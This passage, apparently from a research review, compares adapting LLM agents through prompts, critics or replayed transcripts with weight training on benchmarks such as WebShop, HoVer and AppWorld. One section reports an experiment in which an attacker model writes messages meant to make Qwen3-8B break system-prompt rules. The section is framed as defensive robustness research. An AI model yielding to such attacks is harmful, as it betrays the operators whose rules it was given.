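| Qwen3-4B | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| ECHO, critic frozen | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| ECHO | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

This is weaker evidence of staleness than it appears, because the frozen critic seems to have had no training and may have been poor from the start. A cleaner test would be to train a critic for a while, freeze it, and see whether its advice became less useful. The WebShop training curve does fit staleness, since the version with the frozen critic did well early and then fell behind. The trained critic's comments also became more specific. Early in training, 62% of its WebShop critiques gave only general guidance and 13% identified a precise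 error. By the end, these shares were 9% and 42%.

Kim and colleagues' writing critic also adapts as its generator changes. ICRL avoids the problem partly because its solver and critic share weights.

A frozen generator's behavior doesn't change, so its critic can become outdated only if the tasks change or a provider replaces the model. Developers can also collect the generator's first attempts once and reuse them to train the critic. When the generator is also being trained, attempts from an older version soon stop reflecting its current behavior.

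### What the training requires

All these methods need many new rollouts and access to the generator's weights. SDPO and ICRL also need the probability of each token under two different inputs.

Generating attempts takes most of the time in a training run, according to Verma, because the model produces them one token at a time. Many systems use a separate program to generate them, and if it doesn't receive the latest weights after an update, training continues without warning on attempts from an outdated model. Retries add to the time. ECHO took 11% to 25% longer than GRPO, depending on the task, and used 16 graphics processors for models with at most 7 billion weights. Lin and colleagues allowed only one retry per attempt during training, partly because the whole batch has to wait for the slowest task. SDPO adds less time because the teacher only processes existing answers. Each of its science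 runs took about six hours on four processors.

Finally, an update meant to correct one kind of error can weaken other abilities. SDPO limits this risk by training on the student's own attempts, but Hübotter and colleagues still measured a small average drop in scores on unrelated tests after the programming runs.

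## Frozen or retrained: the direct comparisons

A developer who holds a model's weights can give the model better text, train it, or do both. Most papers on either route measure gains over an untouched model, with their own tasks and budgets, so their results don't show which route is better. A few groups have tried both on the same tasks. Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA's evolved prompts with GRPO, and Polezhaev and colleagues compared a frozen generator with a trained critic to a retrained generator. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues compared GRPO with replaying an agent's earlier attempts in its input. In *CLaaS* (2026), Fallah, Naihin and colleagues compared weight updates with a written record of past attacks on the model. In *Learning, Fast and Slow* (2026), Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues trained the prompt and the weights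 together.

The scores below are percentages, and the first row averages six measures. HoVer-hard is a difficult version of the claim-checking task HoVer, and in CodeIO the model predicts a program's output.

| Text for the frozen model | Model and tasks | Neither | Text | Weights | Both | Attempts used to learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt evolved by GEPA | Qwen3-8B, six tasks | 45.2 | 54.9 | 48.9 | – | Text: 1,839 to 7,051 per task; weights: 24,000 |
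| Trained critic's comments | Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 21.6 | 46.9 | 49.7 | 63.6 | Critic: 2,000 steps; generator: 1,120 steps |
| Replayed attempts | Qwen3.5-9B, 109 agent tasks | 28.8 | 49.4 | 37.0 | 51.6 | 32 per task for each |
| Prompt evolved by GEPA | Qwen3-8B, CodeIO | 22.8 | 30.2 | 41.4 | 43.7 | Weights: about 280,000 |
| Prompt evolved by GEPA | Qwen3-8B, HoVer-hard | 2.6 | 10.1 | 19.7 | 22.9 | Weights: 256 per step |
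| Records of past attacks | Qwen3-8B, 100 scenarios | 27.2 | 24.1 | 75.2 | – | At most 3 per scenario |

Neither route wins everywhere, but the combination had the best score in all four rows that include it.

### An evolved prompt against GRPO

GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks:

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 |
| HoVer | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 |
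| IFBench | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 |
| PUPA | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 |

Nearly all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer, where the model has to search for documents. On the other four tasks, GEPA's average lead is less than a point. GRPO's win on AIME is uncertain. The test has 30 questions, each attempted five times, and GRPO got 57 of the 150 attempts right while GEPA got 48, a difference equivalent to about two questions.

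The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts is based only on the 678 rollouts GEPA needed to find its best IFBench prompt, but the whole IFBench search took 3,593. By total budget, GEPA used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts than GRPO, depending on the task. These ratios somewhat understate the difference, because GEPA's totals include validation rollouts, while GRPO's 24,000 were all for training.

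GRPO may have needed more training. It ran for 500 steps, and in each step the model attempted four problems 12 times each. HotpotQA had 150 training problems, so the model attempted each one about 160 times. Its score rose by one point. Agrawal and colleagues note that other recent work with GRPO uses up to hundreds of thousands of attempts.

GRPO also trained only an adapter, which limits how the model can change. To check whether this hurt GRPO's results, Agrawal and colleagues used it to train all the weights on a simplified version of HoVer in which the model writes a single search query. GEPA's lead was similar, so the adapter probably doesn't explain the result on HoVer. They did not repeat the check on the other tasks.

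The two methods also learned from different information. GEPA received written feedback, which on IFBench described each instruction the answer had broken, while GRPO received only a score. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of storing lessons in a prompt from the benefit of reading written feedback. SDPO, which trains the weights using such feedback, would have been a closer match for GEPA.

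### A critic for a retrained generator

Polezhaev and colleagues trained their Qwen3-4B generator directly on MuSiQue until it stopped improving. They then froze it and trained a new critic for it. These are the success rates with supplied passages:

| Generator | No critic | Critic trained with the original generator | Critic trained with the retrained generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.56% | 46.88% | – |
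| Retrained | 49.69% | 51.69% | 63.56% |

The retrained generator alone and the original generator with its critic score 2.8 points apart, and each score has a standard error of almost three points, so they are effectively tied. Polezhaev and colleagues don't claim that a critic is better than direct training. They developed the method partly for models that only the provider can train.

Comparing the two critics tests for critic staleness, which ECHO's experiment with a frozen critic did not. The old critic had raised the original generator's success rate by 25 points, but it raised the retrained generator's by only 2, while the new critic raised it by almost 14. Qwen3.8-27B started at a similar level (46.63%) and gained more than 9 points from the old critic, so a lack of room for improvement does not explain the small gain. More likely, direct training had already taught the generator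 most of what the old critic would have advised.

Freezing the generator did not reduce the computation needed for training. The original critic trained for 2,000 steps and the generator for 1,120, with the same batch size, and the frozen generator still had to complete a task for every usable critique. If a developer can train the generator and cares about only one task, it makes sense to train the generator first and add a critic if the gain justifies running a second model. An advantage of the critic is that it can also be used with other generators.

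### Replaying earlier attempts

Mirtaheri and colleagues studied agents that keep working in one environment. Their 109 tasks form four groups: bug reports for the Python library xarray, file management in AppWorld, temperature measurements in ScienceWorld, and faulty queries to a financial database. The agent worked through each group one task at a time, in five different orders. Its first 16 attempts at each task determined the score. Only then did it learn from those attempts and make 16 more to learn from. The scores therefore measure how much earlier tasks helped with later ones.

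For the text route, the program put complete transcripts of earlier attempts and their outcomes into the agent's input, up to 75,776 tokens. It added no reflections, summaries or advice. The experiment therefore tests keeping experience in the input, but it doesn't show how written self-reflection would have compared.

The researchers tried four rules for choosing transcripts. The best rule kept one successful attempt per task until the space was full:

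| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Transcripts | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Transcripts and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

With this rule, adding GRPO raised the average by only 2.2 points and lowered the AppWorld score. But GRPO raised the average with all four rules, so the case for combining the two is stronger than that figure suggests. With the rule that also kept failed attempts and stopped when the space was full, GRPO added 6.3 points and improved results in all 20 combinations of environment and task order.

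The test favors methods that learn quickly, because early tasks count as much as late ones and a transcript can help on the next task. GRPO had between 672 and 1,408 attempts per environment to learn from, far fewer than the 24,000 in the comparison with GEPA. On the database, which had twice as many tasks, GRPO alone did slightly better than the transcripts.

With the transcripts, the agent also looked up less code and documentation, which was reasonable because it could read in an old transcript how an app's commands work. But it also skipped checks that each new task still required. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted a corrected query without running any query first. When the researchers added GRPO, the agent at first skipped running queries too, then gradually resumed it, while still doing fewer of the unnecessary lookups.

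One AppWorld task asks the agent to split last month's electricity bill equally among four people and request each roommate's share. The bill was $119, so each share was $29.75. In one attempt with transcripts alone, the agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted immediately. In one attempt with both transcripts and GRPO, it divided 119 by 4, sent the requests and read them back before submitting. Such a final check appeared in 6% of the attempts with transcripts alone and 44% of those with GRPO added. With transcripts alone, 10 of the 16 attempts succeeded, compared with all 16 when GRPO was added.

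Mirtaheri and colleagues suggest that an old transcript encourages shortcuts that may not suit the current task, and that GRPO makes a shortcut less likely when it leads to failure. This is plausible, but they did not force or block checks and measure the effect on scores. Running a query is also an imperfect check, because a query can run without errors and still compute the wrong thing. In one database task, the agent trained with GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and succeeded in only two, while the agent with transcripts and SDPO never ran one and succeeded in six.

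SDPO alone scored below the untrained agent. Mirtaheri and colleagues suspect that its teacher, which also relies on extra text in its input, takes the same shortcuts as an agent given transcripts and passes them on to the student. SDPO also made only three weight updates per task, while GRPO made eight.

### A case where weight updates won

In Fallah and colleagues' experiments, SDPO was by far the best method. Qwen3-8B had to obey a system prompt with several rules while another model wrote messages designed to make it break one. The attacker had up to three tries per scenario and changed its approach after each. The researchers divided 100 scenarios into five batches and tested the model on all 100 after each batch.

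| Method | Final score, all batches | Average on batches not yet seen | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 27.2 | – | – |
| Records in the input | 24.1 | 28.3 | 8.9 |
| PPO | 49.0 | 37.6 | 5.4 |
| SDPO | 75.2 | 61.2 | 4.2 |

Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the best score on an earlier batch to the final score on that batch. The final score includes scenarios the model had trained on, but the middle column shows that SDPO also helped on new scenarios.

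The text route was at a disadvantage in this experiment. Each record contained an attack, whether the model had resisted it and some feedback, but not the model's reply, so the records included no examples of a successful defense. SDPO's teacher, by contrast, had access to successful replies. The feedback in the records was generic, mostly a reminder that system instructions take priority. The program also put the records into the system prompt, including the attacks, which is risky for a model that has trouble ignoring attacks. Prompts longer than 20,000 tokens lost their oldest records. SDPO therefore beat a weak form of memory, and it is unclear how an evolved prompt or a set of successful transcripts would have done.

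Even so, retraining the weights may suit this task better. Each scenario has a new combination of rules, so the details of an old attack are of limited use, but a general habit of prioritizing the system prompt helps every time.

Reusing data may explain part of SDPO's better result here. Fallah and colleagues stored the model's replies and used each one for up to 50 weight updates. When they kept replies for only one update, SDPO's final score was 45.3. Mirtaheri and colleagues used each set of attempts for a single SDPO update.

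### Training the prompt and the weights together

Fast-Slow Training, the method of Tiwari and colleagues, alternates between searching for better prompts and updating the model's weights. Every six weight updates, GEPA searches for prompts that suit the current model and returns up to eight, which tend to succeed on different problems. During the next six updates, the training program divides the attempts at each problem evenly among these prompts and compares all the attempts as one group, much as GRPO does.

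The method reached reinforcement learning's best score in a third of the steps on CodeIO and HoVer-hard, and in about 70% of the steps on mathematics. To estimate where each run would level off, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its scores. The estimated ceilings were higher with Fast-Slow Training on all three tasks:

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Fast-Slow Training |
|---|---|---|
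| CodeIO | 43.0% | 47.4% |
| Mathematics | 46.4% | 49.2% |
| HoVer-hard | 17.3% | 25.0% |

These are extrapolations, and the estimated HoVer-hard gap is probably too large. The estimated ceiling for reinforcement learning is below its best measured score of 19.7%, and the best measured scores differ by 3.2 points rather than the estimated 7.7. In a shorter experiment with the larger Qwen3-32B, the estimated gap was 2.4 points.

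Optimizing the prompt first and then training the weights with that prompt scored 41.5% on CodeIO and 19.3% on HoVer-hard, about the same as reinforcement learning with the ordinary prompt. Reversing the order helped more. In a separate HoVer-hard test, optimizing the prompt with GEPA after reinforcement learning raised the score from 16.4% to 19.3%, while Fast-Slow Training reached 21.2%. Much of Fast-Slow Training's gain therefore seems to come from letting the prompt and the weights adapt to each other.

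Tiwari and colleagues also measured drift, or how far the trained model's token probabilities had moved from the original model's. At the same task score, Fast-Slow Training produced up to 70% less drift, partly because some of the improvement comes from the prompt instead of the weights. In the same HoVer-hard test, the weights from Fast-Slow Training scored only 11.6% with the original prompt, compared with 16.4% for the weights from reinforcement learning, so they had also learned less about the task. Without the evolved prompt, the model trained with Fast-Slow Training would lose nearly half of its final score.

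Drift matters because a model that has specialized in one task may have trouble learning another. To test this, the researchers trained models on mathematics or physics with each method, then used ordinary reinforcement learning to teach them HoVer-hard. The model first trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning fell to a HoVer-hard score of about zero within 40 steps and never recovered, while the one first trained with Fast-Slow Training learned the new task almost as well as an untrained model. For the models first trained on physics, the final HoVer-hard scores were 19.9% with reinforcement learning and 24.2% with Fast-Slow Training.

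Lower drift can't fully explain this pattern, because the two methods had drifted about equally on mathematics, where the difference in later learning was greatest. Lower drift also did not clearly protect existing abilities, since the two methods had similar average scores on other benchmarks. The evidence that Fast-Slow Training keeps a model able to learn is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduces forgetting.

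### Why the results disagree

The amount of training is one likely reason the results conflict. On HoVer, GEPA beat GRPO by almost 14 points, but on HoVer-hard, reinforcement learning beat a GEPA prompt by almost 10. Both experiments used Qwen3-8B, and Lakshya Agrawal was a lead author of both papers. The CodeIO comparison came after 1,100 training steps of 256 attempts each, or about 282,000 attempts, while GRPO had 24,000 in the GEPA paper. The training methods and task difficulty also differed, so the reversal can't be attributed to the amount of training alone.

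Text does not always work better when there are few attempts, though. In the experiment with attacks, weight updates did better after at most 300 replies, helped by written feedback and repeated use of the same data.

Written feedback helps most when nearly every attempt fails. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model to find a path between two points in a graph, a task it almost never solved at first. Reinforcement learning alone made almost no progress for about 250 steps. With Fast-Slow Training, GEPA wrote prompts using feedback on where each proposed path had gone wrong, and scores began to rise after about 50 steps. The model solved only a few problems with the first prompts, but reinforcement learning could then reward those successes.

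The results also depend on what the tasks have in common. The xarray tasks all involve one code library, and the AppWorld tasks use the same apps, so an agent can reuse facts it reads in a transcript. Mathematics problems share fewer of these facts. In Tiwari and colleagues' mathematics run, the trained weights accounted for almost all of the rise from 20.0% to 47.2%, which is consistent with GRPO's lead on AIME.

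There is another possible explanation for that run's result. Qwen3-8B was already too good at the mathematics problems to show much improvement, so the researchers started from a less polished version of the model. That version followed instructions less well, which may have limited how much better instructions could help.

### Paying once or paying at every use

Training costs money once, whereas extra prompt text adds a small cost to every call. Suppose a training run costs $500 and input costs $0.10 per million tokens. An evolved prompt that adds 1,000 tokens costs an extra $0.0001 per call, so the training run would pay for itself only after five million calls. A full set of replayed attempts, at 75,776 tokens, costs about $0.0076 per call. If the agent makes 20 calls per task, training becomes cheaper after about 3,300 tasks. With caching, at the 82.6% saving that ACE reports, it would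 take about 19,000 tasks.

Showing an agent transcripts of past attempts can help it finish a task in fewer turns. In one ScienceWorld task, an agent with transcripts finished in 12 turns and an agent trained with GRPO took 19, while an untrained agent without them reached the 30-turn limit before finishing. The agent with transcripts still read far more text in total, but taking fewer turns saves time, and it saves money when the agent's tools are expensive.

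A critic is a second model that has to read the attempt so far each time it comments, which adds computation that a retrained generator working alone doesn't need.

Trained weights have to be stored, and a developer who moves to a new base model has to train again. An evolved prompt can move with less loss, as GEPA's prompts did from Qwen3-8B to GPT-4.1 mini.

Fast-Slow Training takes longer per step than reinforcement learning but needs fewer steps. On CodeIO, a step took 329 seconds instead of 163, but the method matched reinforcement learning's best score with a third as many steps, in about two thirds of the time and with 51% fewer attempts. On mathematics, it used only 16% fewer attempts. The outside model that wrote the new prompts cost less than $10 per run. Running GEPA, the prompt search, every 48 steps instead of every six reduced computation, cutting the search's share of all attempts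 from about 42% to 6%, but it also lowered the CodeIO score from 42.8% to 39.9%.

Fallah and colleagues say weight updates add effectively no time, because their system trains while the agent works. An update takes 5 to 10 seconds and a scenario takes 30 to 60, so the agent rarely has to wait. But the system needs a second H100 processor for training, which an agent with a frozen model would not need.
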